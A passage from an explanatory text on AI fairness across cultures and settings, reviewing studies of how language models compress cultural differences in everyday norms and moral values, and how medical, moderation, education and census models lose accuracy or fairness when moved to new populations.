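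Zhang and colleagues also limited each answer to a single *token*, a word or part of a word, so the models could not write out any reasoning. In CAPRI, written reasoning gave models the most help in acting on what they had inferred. A similar test of difference awareness that allowed written reasoning and used questions about actual law would test more fairly whether models can apply a rule that treats groups differently.

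## Surveys: model judgments compared with those of people in many societies

The tests so far scored models against answers that a website or the researchers supplied. With surveys, researchers instead ask people in many societies and a model the same questions, then check whether the model's answers differ between societies as much as people's do, and in the same places.

A model could match the worldwide average of people's moral preferences and still give the same answer for every country, so comparing worldwide averages is not enough. In the Moral Machine (2018), an online experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) compared models with people on nine preferences from such dilemmas, for example sparing the young rather than the old. *LLMs Can Better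 Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often come close to the preferences of people worldwide.

Other researchers looked at countries separately. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers often differ from those of people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) told models which country to answer for and compared the answers with nationally representative surveys of broad values. The models appeared to be less accurate for poorer and non-English-speaking populations. But broad values don't determine the answers to most everyday questions, such as whether it is rude to eat on a bus.

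### 150 scenarios in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested models on such questions in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used the survey from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviours such as arguing, kissing and using a mobile phone are in situations such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. The survey combines 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, and ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, and a society's average for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings.

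The researchers asked a model to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give, repeating each question five times and averaging the answers. They first found two patterns in GPT-5's estimates, then publicly registered both as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held in all three models, so the patterns are unlikely to be flukes of one dataset. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

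Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated strongly with the survey averages across the 150 scenarios (.83 to .87). For example, the models rated laughing as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. But people in most societies rank the scenarios in much the same order, so a model that gave every society the same worldwide ratings would also score well. This correlation is therefore a weak test of whether a model captures cultural differences.

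### The size of the differences and their pattern

Eriksson and colleagues therefore took each scenario separately and compared societies. They measured the size of the differences by the standard deviation (SD), roughly how far a typical society lies from the average:

compression = (SD of the model's estimates across societies) / (SD of the survey averages across societies)

A value of 1 means that the model's estimates vary as much across societies as people's answers do, and a value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar. The researchers measured the pattern of differences by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies. The correlation is 1 if the model gets the societies' relative positions exactly right and 0 if its estimates are unrelated to the real differences.

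The next table gives invented ratings for eating on a bus in four societies.

| | Survey | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Society 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Society 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Society 4 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Compression | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Model A puts the societies in the right order but halves the distances between them, so anyone who knew this could correct its estimates by doubling those distances. Model B's estimates vary by the right amount but are assigned to the wrong societies. Only Model C, which has both faults, resembles the real models. Their compression averaged 0.43 to 0.49 over the 150 scenarios, and their correlation averaged 0.23 to 0.33.

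Part of the shortfall comes from the survey, because averages of a few dozen people contain chance variation. That variation makes societies look more different than they are and lowers the correlation. After the researchers corrected for it, compression was 0.47 to 0.54. The correlation, which they also corrected for inconsistency in the models' answers, was .26 to .40.

Compression alone need not be a mistake, because someone who knows little about a society does best to guess close to the world average. In the invented example, Model C's mean squared error is 1.20. Rating every society at 0, the average of the four, gives an error of 1.25, which is only slightly worse. Stretching Model C's estimates until they vary as much as the survey raises the error to 1.78. If a model gets the average across societies right, its squared error is smallest when compression equals the correlation. By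 that standard, the real models' estimates varied more between societies than their low correlation with the survey justified. The low correlation is therefore the more serious fault, and enlarging the differences alone would make the estimates worse.

Eriksson and colleagues could not determine whether the models lack information about particular societies or whether the prompts failed to bring it out. The models understated differences between countries but exaggerated differences between situations, such as a party and a funeral. Within a society, their ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much from scenario to scenario as people's did, so they were not giving moderate ratings across the board. Their ratings were also stricter than people's on average, by 0.19 to 0.64 points.

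The wording of the question made little difference to compression. It stayed well below 1 in every model, both when the researchers asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society and when they used a scale from 0 to 100.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The correlation depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5 it averaged .62 for kissing on the mouth and .58 for flirting, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of the behaviours was similar for the other models.

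The behaviours that models handled well were mostly those people consider vulgar. The survey had asked some respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often respondents chose "vulgar" for a behaviour, rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models identified which societies were stricter about it. The researchers had registered this as their second prediction, and it held after they allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario.

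Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so these differences appear more often in training text. Travel guides warn about kissing in public, for example, but few discuss newspapers. If so, models will be least reliable on customs that locals take for granted and nobody writes down. The researchers treat this explanation as provisional because the survey covers only 15 behaviours.

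The models' estimates of how norms have changed fit the same explanation. A survey some twenty years earlier had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies, and the researchers asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. People had become more permissive in 56% of the scenarios that changed, so always guessing "more permissive" would have been right that often. Gemini got the direction right for 65%, and the other three models for only 46% to 52%. Listening to music on headphones had become much more acceptable, which is easy to infer from the spread of headphones. Without the headphone scenarios, the correlation between GPT-5's estimates of change and the measured changes fell from .24 to −.08. A model may therefore miss a gradual change in custom even when it estimates the present norm fairly well.

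### Asking in the local language

People had taken the survey in their own languages, but the models had read English prompts, so the researchers repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in a language used in the local survey. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlation rose by .04 to .12. The models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. In Claude Opus 4.6, compression went from 0.41 to 0.82.

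More variation between countries is useful only if it matches the real differences between them. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When asked about each country in its own language, Claude gave estimates that again varied almost twice as much as in English, but they matched the real differences no more closely. GPT-5's estimates matched them slightly less closely. GPT-5.4 and Gemini improved, though by no more than the margin of error. A change of language can push all of a model's ratings up or down, which makes countries look more different without making any estimate more accurate.

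Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the cleanest test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. The models failed to distinguish the two countries even though every prompt named the country, so translating a product into Arabic is not enough to adapt it to Algeria.

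Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) reached a similar conclusion about moral and civic questions. They prompted one model in several languages and compared its answers with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied with the language, but this variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

### Development and the country a model assumes

The models were much less accurate for some societies than for others. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' estimates with individual respondents' ratings, which also differ from their society's average. In a typical society, Claude's estimates were closer to that average than the ratings of 82% of respondents. For the other models, the figure ranged from 46% to 58%. But in the society where each model did worst, 83% to 98% of respondents came at least as close to the average as the model did.

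All four models made smaller errors in societies with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between development and error was −.52 to −.77 after the researchers removed each society's overall difference in strictness. Most of this link disappeared when they accounted for two other properties of the survey averages, so it may not mean that the models know more about rich countries.

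Two factors accounted for much of the association between a society's development and the models' errors. The first was how much a society's average ratings varied from scenario to scenario. These averages tended to vary more in developed societies. Because the models gave widely spread ratings for every society, they would fit developed societies better even without specific knowledge of them. The second was how unusual a society's norms were, since the models made larger errors where norms were far from the world average. With both factors included, development had only a small remaining association with error, which was statistically distinguishable from zero in just two of the models.

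This adjustment doesn't settle the cause. Development and the spread of the ratings are so strongly correlated (r = .71) that statistics cannot cleanly separate their effects. Careless answers could also narrow the spread of a society's average ratings, and Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues report that the share of people who passed the attention check varied dramatically between societies. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be faults in the survey. But if the survey is roughly right, the estimates are still less accurate for people in less developed societies, whatever the reason.

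The models did not capture the distinctive norms of Western societies especially well. Depending on the model, they reproduced 18% to 29% of Western societies' departures from the world average, compared with 26% to 44% for Asian societies.

When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. This resembles the English-speaking default that Arif and colleagues found in smaller models. But the ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual average ratings in the survey, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model. An American who doesn't name a country may therefore get a model's inaccurate picture of American norms.

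### Moral values in 48 countries

Research has found that models overestimate how strongly people hold moral values in some regions and underestimate it in others. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with people's answers to a survey on six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The survey asked 90,802 people in 48 countries to rate statements from one to five. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

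The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from the survey results in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, but the underestimates remained. The pattern was the same under a second theory of morality, tested with data from 63 countries.

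Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping, a word that usually suggests an exaggerated difference. But compression, which places countries too close together, could produce the same errors. Suppose people average 3.4 in Canada and 4.2 in Nigeria, and a model estimates 3.7 and 3.9. It overestimates Canada and underestimates Nigeria, but it ranks them correctly. A model that estimated 4.0 for Canada and 3.5 for Nigeria would err in the same directions, but it would also wrongly portray Canadians as the more morally concerned, which would be more insulting to Nigerians. The direction of the errors alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

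The cause is also uncertain. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the patterns probably reflect the training data and how companies adapt models for use as chatbots. The survey comparison did not separate the two. The GPT models in the study are several generations old, although the everyday-norms results make it unlikely that newer models are completely free of the problem.

### Disagreement within a country

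A national average hides disagreement within the country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied this in *Whose Norms?* with scenes in which a local custom conflicts with someone's own preference. In one, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine wants to leave some food to show satisfaction, although it is polite to finish the meal. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, Britain, India, South Africa and the United States what they would do and what most people there would consider appropriate. They collected 4,098 judgments about 63 scenes.

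People agreed least about scenes set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people who know a custom well also know when it is negotiable, while outsiders understand it more simply. The survey's design could also have contributed, because it told participants which option followed the local expectation. People who knew nothing about Ukraine could all agree by picking that option. Under either explanation, asking outsiders to label a country's customs could make those customs look more settled than they are.

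People's own choices also differed from what they judged appropriate. Brazilians put the personal preference first in 42% of their own choices, but in only 30% of their judgments about what was appropriate. South Africans did so in 34% of their choices and 41% of their judgments. A model trained on answers to one of these questions would learn something different from a model trained on answers to the other, much as with the descriptive and normative labels for dogs and school meals.

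Borah and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often, but no model reliably tracked how divided people were. The correlation between human agreement and model agreement across scenes was at best .24. If 55% of people would follow one custom and 95% another, a model that recommends following both matches the majority both times, but its answers don't reflect that people are almost evenly split on the first.

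The researchers' method may make the models look worse than they are, because they inferred a model's uncertainty from how much its answers changed when the prompt assigned it different countries, ages and genders. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models directly what proportion of people would choose each answer, or how widely answers would vary. On American moral scenarios and on questions about family life from a survey of 32 countries, this recovered the range of human answers better than common methods such as asking the same question repeatedly. Developers may be able to get useful information about disagreement by asking for it. The indirect method doesn't explain the compression between countries, because Eriksson and colleagues had already asked directly for each society's average.

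In a larger set of scenes, models also favored personal preference over custom more often in some countries than in others. Llama 3.1 did so most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. So someone in Pakistan who wanted to depart from a custom would tend to get less support than someone in Australia. The comparison is imperfect because the scenes involved different customs in each country, and setting aside a religious rule is a bigger step than leaving a small tip. Changing a person's age or gender shifted the average result by only about one percentage point.

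In tests with two options, a model's answers can also depend on how the options are labelled or ordered. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers. Borah and colleagues tested the effect of option order. When asked what it would personally do, the small OLMo model followed the custom 42% of the time if that option came first and 88% if it came second. They randomised the order in their main benchmark, which stops this bias from consistently favouring one side, but individual answers from a model this sensitive to order still mean little.

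### From a wrong estimate to an unfair decision

These comparisons depend on how well the surveys represent each society. In the everyday-norms survey, students made up about 70% of the average society's sample, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, but this is weak evidence because most of the full sample were students. Stronger evidence is that the survey's results on belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlated at .73 to .85 with those of nationally representative surveys. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' answers was still only .30. The sampling therefore probably does not explain most of the models' failure, but the norms of older or rural people may differ from the survey's figures.

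Treating each country as one culture is another problem. A model could accurately describe the customs of a country's largest religious group but be wrong about everyone else. It could also score badly because the survey recruited in only one city. Researchers would need samples from different regions, religions and age groups within each country to tell these cases apart.

The surveys also record opinions, which people don't always act on. Someone may rate phone calls on a bus as inappropriate and still make them. Opinions may be what matters for a system that advises travellers how to avoid giving offence, but a system that flags unusual behaviour as suspicious depends more on what people actually do, which neither survey observed.

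A wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision only if it falls on the other side of the system's threshold for acting from the true value. Suppose a monitoring system objects to any behaviour with an estimated average rating below zero. The world average for some behaviour is −0.5, but people in one society rate it +0.3. A model that halves the difference from the world average will estimate −0.1, and the system will object to conduct that local people accept. If they had rated it +0.9, the model would have estimated +0.2 and the system would not have objected. Compression is therefore most dangerous when a society's rating is only slightly past the threshold and the world average is on the other side. Errors in the pattern can cause wrong decisions anywhere, as with Society 2 in the invented example, where people accept eating on a bus but Model C estimates that they disapprove.

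An accurate estimate can lead to an unfair decision too. A model might correctly predict that most people in an American town consider headscarves inappropriate for shop cashiers. An employer who used that prediction to reject applicants who wear them would still be breaking the law that protected Samantha Elauf.

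## Measurements of systems used outside the setting they were trained in

Surveys can show that a model misjudges a society's norms, but to count a system's wrong decisions, researchers have to apply it to people in a new place and check its answers. They have done this with hospital, university and census records, which include the right answers. On social media, outsiders depend mostly on what companies disclose and what users and moderators tell them.

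A system may make more errors in a new setting for any of three reasons. The *population* may differ, for instance because the patients are older. The *measurement* may differ because the new place records the same facts in another way. Or the *rule* that decides the right answer may differ. Only a different rule is a mismatch of laws, customs or values, but the other two changes can hurt people just as badly, and the three are often hard to tell apart in the data.

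### From American to Colombian skin patients

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs and patients' details. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, and tested it on 1,924 other American cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the model's first three suggestions included the right condition.

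On the American cases, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, so a developer could reasonably have called the model fair. On the Colombian cases, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of which things cause which. Age and sex affect which skin conditions people get, and all three affect what the photograph looks like. They then worked through the diagram in order:

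1. They compared patients' ages and sexes directly. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40, while the balance of men and women was similar.
2. They weighted the cases so that both countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, and compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories (the 26 conditions and "other") still differed significantly.
3. They weighted the cases again to match age, sex and condition, and compared the photographs, using a model's outputs as a summary of each image. These differed too. For example, in one group of older women with the same diagnosis, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five.

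The weighting matters because an older population will have more age-related conditions. Without the weighting, the second step would only have measured the difference in age again.

Schrouff and colleagues call a shift *compound* when several parts of the data change at once, as all three did here. Every known guarantee that fairness will carry over, such as the one for equalized odds under label shift, requires some part to stay the same, so none applied.

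The population and the photographs had clearly changed, but it is uncertain whether the rule had. The second step would detect a difference in how common a disease is or in how doctors assign diagnoses, but it cannot distinguish the two. If Colombian doctors use the name "seborrheic dermatitis" for rashes that American doctors call eczema, the model would make errors in Colombia even on identical skin.

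### Two kinds of intensive care unit

The second experiment by Schrouff and colleagues used data from one American hospital system. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The right answer doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis or opinion, because length of stay is measured the same way in both units.

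Fairness still did not carry over. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, so an auditor who recorded only its size would have missed that it affected different people. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues found differences in patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. After allowing for these, they detected no further change in laboratory results and vital signs or in length of stay. This is weak evidence that these stayed the same, because small differences are hard to detect. They advise using their tests to find likely problems rather than to certify stability.

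This experiment also shows why real shifts tend to change many parts of the data together. The model had no record of why a patient had been admitted, and that reason influences almost everything else. Heart patients in these units were more often men, had more vascular disease and received different drugs.

The researchers then tried to make the model fairer before moving it, adjusting its predictions in the general units until the equalized-odds gap between age groups was almost zero. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased that gap from 0.05 to 0.16, and the largest accuracy gap between age groups rose to 11.4 points. A fairness certificate based on the general units would therefore have been misleading in the cardiac units.

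### A variable recorded in two ways

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up about two-fifths of the new patients.

The researchers' method searches for subgroups with a large loss of accuracy, then tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it. It identified the number of emergency department visits. The team checked this variable and found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, changes in the patient mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. Without this check, the loss could easily have been blamed on poverty or on differences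 in how the two hospitals care for people.

Much of the apparent difference between populations therefore came from differences in measurement. Retraining the model on local patients might have hidden this problem without anyone learning what it was.

Most medical models are tested less thoroughly than this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 reported a test at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy in those tests fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven reported checking whether the AI was fair to different groups of mothers, and five of those found gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

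A model can pass a test at a second hospital because that hospital happens to resemble the one where it was trained, then fail at a third. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that predicted risks became less accurate the more a new group differed from the original one.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

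Patients misjudged by a hospital's model usually agree with the company that built it about what a correct answer is, but users misjudged by a content moderation model often don't.

In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), the consultancy BSR examined how Meta, Facebook's owner, treated Arabic and Hebrew posts during an outbreak of fighting. Meta commissioned it after its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against moderation decisions, asked for an independent review. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, and studied internal data and individual cases.

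BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts without a user report at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta had intended this, and called it unintentional bias.

Several causes contributed. Meta had a *classifier* (software that sorts posts into categories) for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because its training labels came from reviewers who may not have understood the dialect. Meta may also have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who spoke another dialect. The number of cases also rose to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days.

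Other removals followed from the rules themselves. Meta forbids praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, which disproportionately identify as Muslim. Hamas, which governed Gaza, is on the list. Meta's policy made no exception for praising what such a group did as a government, so Palestinians could not share some kinds of political comment that Israelis could.

Nobody knew what share of posts in each language actually broke the rules, which is an important gap in the review. Removal rates can't provide that share because, like the welfare system's flag rates, they combine correct decisions with mistakes. Suppose a platform catches 80% of violations in each of two languages, and removes 3% of all posts in the first and 1% in the second. If it wrongly removes 0.5% of innocent posts in both, violations must be five times as common in the first language (3.1% against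 0.6%). But the removal rates would be the same if violations made up 0.6% of posts in both languages and the platform wrongly removed about 2.5% of innocent posts in the first language and 0.5% in the second.

BSR identified particular removals as mistakes, which is better evidence than removal rates alone. Its report is good evidence that Palestinians suffered wrongful removals and that the two languages had unequal enforcement systems. But BSR could not determine how much enforcement there should have been in each language, and it published no error rates because the data did not meet its standard for detailed disclosure. The report therefore doesn't establish how much more likely an Arabic post that broke no rules was to be removed than a similar post in the other language.

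Outsiders still cannot calculate this. Meta (2025) reported in its final update on the review that since November 2024 it has prioritized sending Arabic posts to moderators who probably understand the dialect. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures from before and after the change. It has also dropped BSR's proposal to track how common hateful posts against particular groups are, citing limited resources.

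### Weak language skill and unfamiliar customs

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) looked at a wider range of places in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. They studied content moderation in four languages with little good training data: Maghrebi Arabic in North Africa, Kiswahili in East Africa, Tamil in South Asia and Quechua in the Andes. Over 18 months they interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

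In the survey, 57.8% of Tamil users reported that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42.2% of Quechua users, 41.4% of Maghrebi Arabic users and 22.4% of Kiswahili users. Some of the posts will have broken a rule, which Kiswahili users often gave as the reason, so these percentages are not error rates. The Quechua figure may not describe posts in Quechua, since some users said they chose Quechua over Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated.

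The interviews are more informative about causes. Many mistakes came from weak language skills. Companies asked Tunisian moderators to review posts from the Gulf, and mostly Kenyan teams to review posts from Tanzania. Some Tamil posts reached moderators as English machine translations that didn't indicate the original language. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts for *Think Outside the Data* and report that automated moderation systems also struggle with these four languages.

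However, better language skill would not fix every complaint. One way to tell which ones it would fix is to ask whether a fluent local reviewer would have decided differently under the same written rule.

| Case | What was missing | Would a fluent local reviewer have decided differently? |
|---|---|---|
| A post in Palestinian Arabic goes to a reviewer who speaks another dialect | Language skill | Probably |
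| Meta hides the hashtag #AlAqsa because a contractor took the name from a US list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, although users mostly meant the mosque | Local knowledge | Yes |
| A user praises something Hamas did as Gaza's government | An exception in the rule | No |
| A user harasses a Tamil speaker over caste, which the policy does not mention | A local category in the rule | No |
| A video shows clothes that an American platform permits but many viewers in the Maghreb consider immodest | Agreement between the rule and local custom | No |

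In the last three cases, the system may be working as its owner intends. An auditor who took the company's policy as the right answer would find no error, just as the auditor of the shop's headwear system found none when judging it by the norm of the setting it was trained in.

Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube generally apply one set of rules worldwide, while TikTok adapts some rules to the region. TikTok would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. It let Kenyans but not Tanzanians post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant.

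Adapting to local custom reduces one kind of mismatch but isn't always fairer. A woman in the Gulf who posts such a video may be deliberately challenging the custom, and the local rule silences her. Elswah and colleagues raise the same concern about posts on women's rights and LGBTQ+ issues. Local rules are also harder to apply, and several moderators could not remember which interpretation went with which region.

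### Student models that moved well

Fairness doesn't always get worse when a model is used in a new setting. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, exchanged models between four public universities in the United States. The models predicted whether a first-year student would return the following autumn, so that the university could offer help to those likely to leave. Between 57% and 98% of first-year students returned, depending on the university, and the share of students from underrepresented minorities ranged from 14% to 40%.

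The researchers measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who returned above a randomly chosen student who left. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. They calculated the AUC separately for four groups (men and women from underrepresented minorities, and other men and women) and measured unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC.

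| University | Students who return | Gap with its own model | Gap with a model from one other university | Gap with the average of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.12 |
| B | 57% | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.26 |
| C | 94% | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.08 |
| D | 98% | 0.32 | 0.33 to 0.49 | 0.36 |

No move changed the gap by a statistically significant amount. Overall accuracy fell significantly in three of the twelve direct moves. Averaging the predictions of the other three universities' models gave accuracy statistically indistinguishable from a local model's at every university.

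This is encouraging, but the evidence is much stronger for some universities than for others. At A, the margin of error on the local model's gap is about 0.06, so a large increase in unfairness would probably have shown up. At D it is about 0.22, so the rise in the gap from 0.32 to 0.49 when A's model was moved there could be chance or a serious deterioration. "No significant change" also means that existing unfairness carried over. Most of the models performed significantly worse for some group of students than for another, including at the university where they were trained.

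The AUC measures only how well a model ranks students. A model from D, where almost everyone returns, might predict that nearly every student at B will return. It could still rank them correctly and have a high AUC, but an adviser who contacted only students whose predicted chance of returning was below a fixed cut-off might miss most of those who leave. The results therefore do not show that true and false positive rates carried over.

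The conditions were unusually favourable. The population changed a great deal, but the team spent a year putting the four universities' records into a common format and dropped variables they could not reconcile. The rule didn't change, since "enrolled the following autumn" means the same everywhere.

Earlier attempts to use models in new settings had gone less well, according to Gardner and colleagues' review. In 2014 Jayaprakash and colleagues took a system for identifying struggling students from a liberal arts college to four other institutions, and the share of those students it identified fell from 85% to between 61% and 84%. In 2021 Li and colleagues found that models trained on American pupils to predict academic achievement did significantly worse in less developed countries, where the curriculum, tests and pupils may differ.

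### Public insurance in two states

Census data allow a similar comparison with fairly consistent measurements, because the Census Bureau runs the same survey in every state. *Retiring Adult* (2021) turned that survey into standard prediction tasks, including predicting income and public health insurance coverage.

Each state sets some of its own eligibility rules for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so a person may qualify in one state while someone with the same income, age and family does not qualify in another. Singh and colleagues trained a model on 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who had public insurance, and applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana sample, where the same recorded facts were associated with a different insurance status than in Nebraska.

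This result is consistent with a changed rule but doesn't prove one. People in Louisiana might differ in health, or in how readily they apply for insurance, in ways the data may not capture. Singh and colleagues traced the loss to demographic variables as a group, not to a statute. To show that the law caused it, someone would have to compare the two states' eligibility rules and check whether the errors fall on the people those rules treat differently.

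### Telling a changed population from a changed rule

Researchers can split an increase in errors into two parts if they have right answers from both places. Let Z₀ be the error rate for people with given facts in the training setting, and Z₁ the rate for people with the same facts in the setting of use. E₀ and E₁ mean the average over the people in each setting. Singh and colleagues use the identity

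E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first part is the increase that the new mix of people would cause on its own. The second is the increase among people with the same recorded facts.

In the earlier welfare example, the system misjudged 7.75% of claimants in each group in the training setting. At the second office, where the law permits multi-generation households, it misjudged 32% of group one and 9.5% of group two.

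| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in errors | 24.25 points | 1.75 points |
| Due to the new mix of households | 13.75 points | 0 |
| Due to different right answers for the same files | 10.5 points | 1.75 points |

The second row of causes can also include errors that don't come from differences in law. Suppose the law were the same, but the second office counted students home for the holidays as members of the household. Many households on its files would then appear to break the rule when they did not, and the calculation would assign the resulting errors to "different right answers" as well. An unrecorded fact, such as who pays the rent, could have the same effect. This is why Singh and colleagues went back to the hospitals' records rather than relying on the statistics alone.

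A related method tests a model only on new patients who resemble the original ones. If it does well on them, the unfamiliar patients are probably the problem. Otherwise, something else has changed. An ordinary test at a second hospital gives one accuracy figure that combines the two problems. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) applied this method to a group of hospitals and found that errors increased as patients became less like those in the training data, though much more at some hospitals than at others.

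Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually have different error rates for groups whose circumstances differ. They recommend also comparing the groups after weighting them to have the same circumstances. When the welfare rule stayed the same, the false positive rates were 21.3% for group one and 3.2% for group two. If an auditor weights group two so that 30% of its members live in multi-generation households, as in group one, its rate also becomes 21.3%, so the household mix explains the entire gap.

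A gap can be unacceptable even when it can be explained. Innocent members of group one may reasonably object to a system that treats their living arrangements as suspicious. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the goal is accurate prediction for every group, which is more plausible for a diagnosis than for a fraud investigation. They also warn that both kinds of comparison are unreliable if the data leave people out in a biased way. A welfare office has this problem if it learns the truth only about the claimants it investigates.

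The most direct way to tell whether the rule itself differs between two places would be to have judges from both label the same cases. If American and Colombian dermatologists diagnosed the same photographs differently, the rule for diagnosis would differ. If they agreed, the explanation would have to be the patients or the pictures. For moderation, an auditor could draw posts at random, including ones that the platform left up, and ask speakers of the dialect whether each post breaks the written policy and whether people there would consider it acceptable. The auditor could then measure faulty enforcement by comparing the first answer with the platform's decision, and measure how far the policy departs from local custom by comparing the two answers. The random sample would also supply the violation rates that BSR lacked.

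Timing can also help show whether a new law or a change in population caused a system's errors, because a law takes effect on a particular date and populations usually change gradually. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a method for monitoring a clinical model's fairness over time. The method adds up small departures from the usual gap between groups and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. The project describes it as an initial probe, far from a validated tool. If an AI system used in French schools had suddenly made more errors about long dresses in the week the minister banned the abaya, the ban would be the likely cause, unless the developer had also updated the software that week.

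## Case reports and a court ruling

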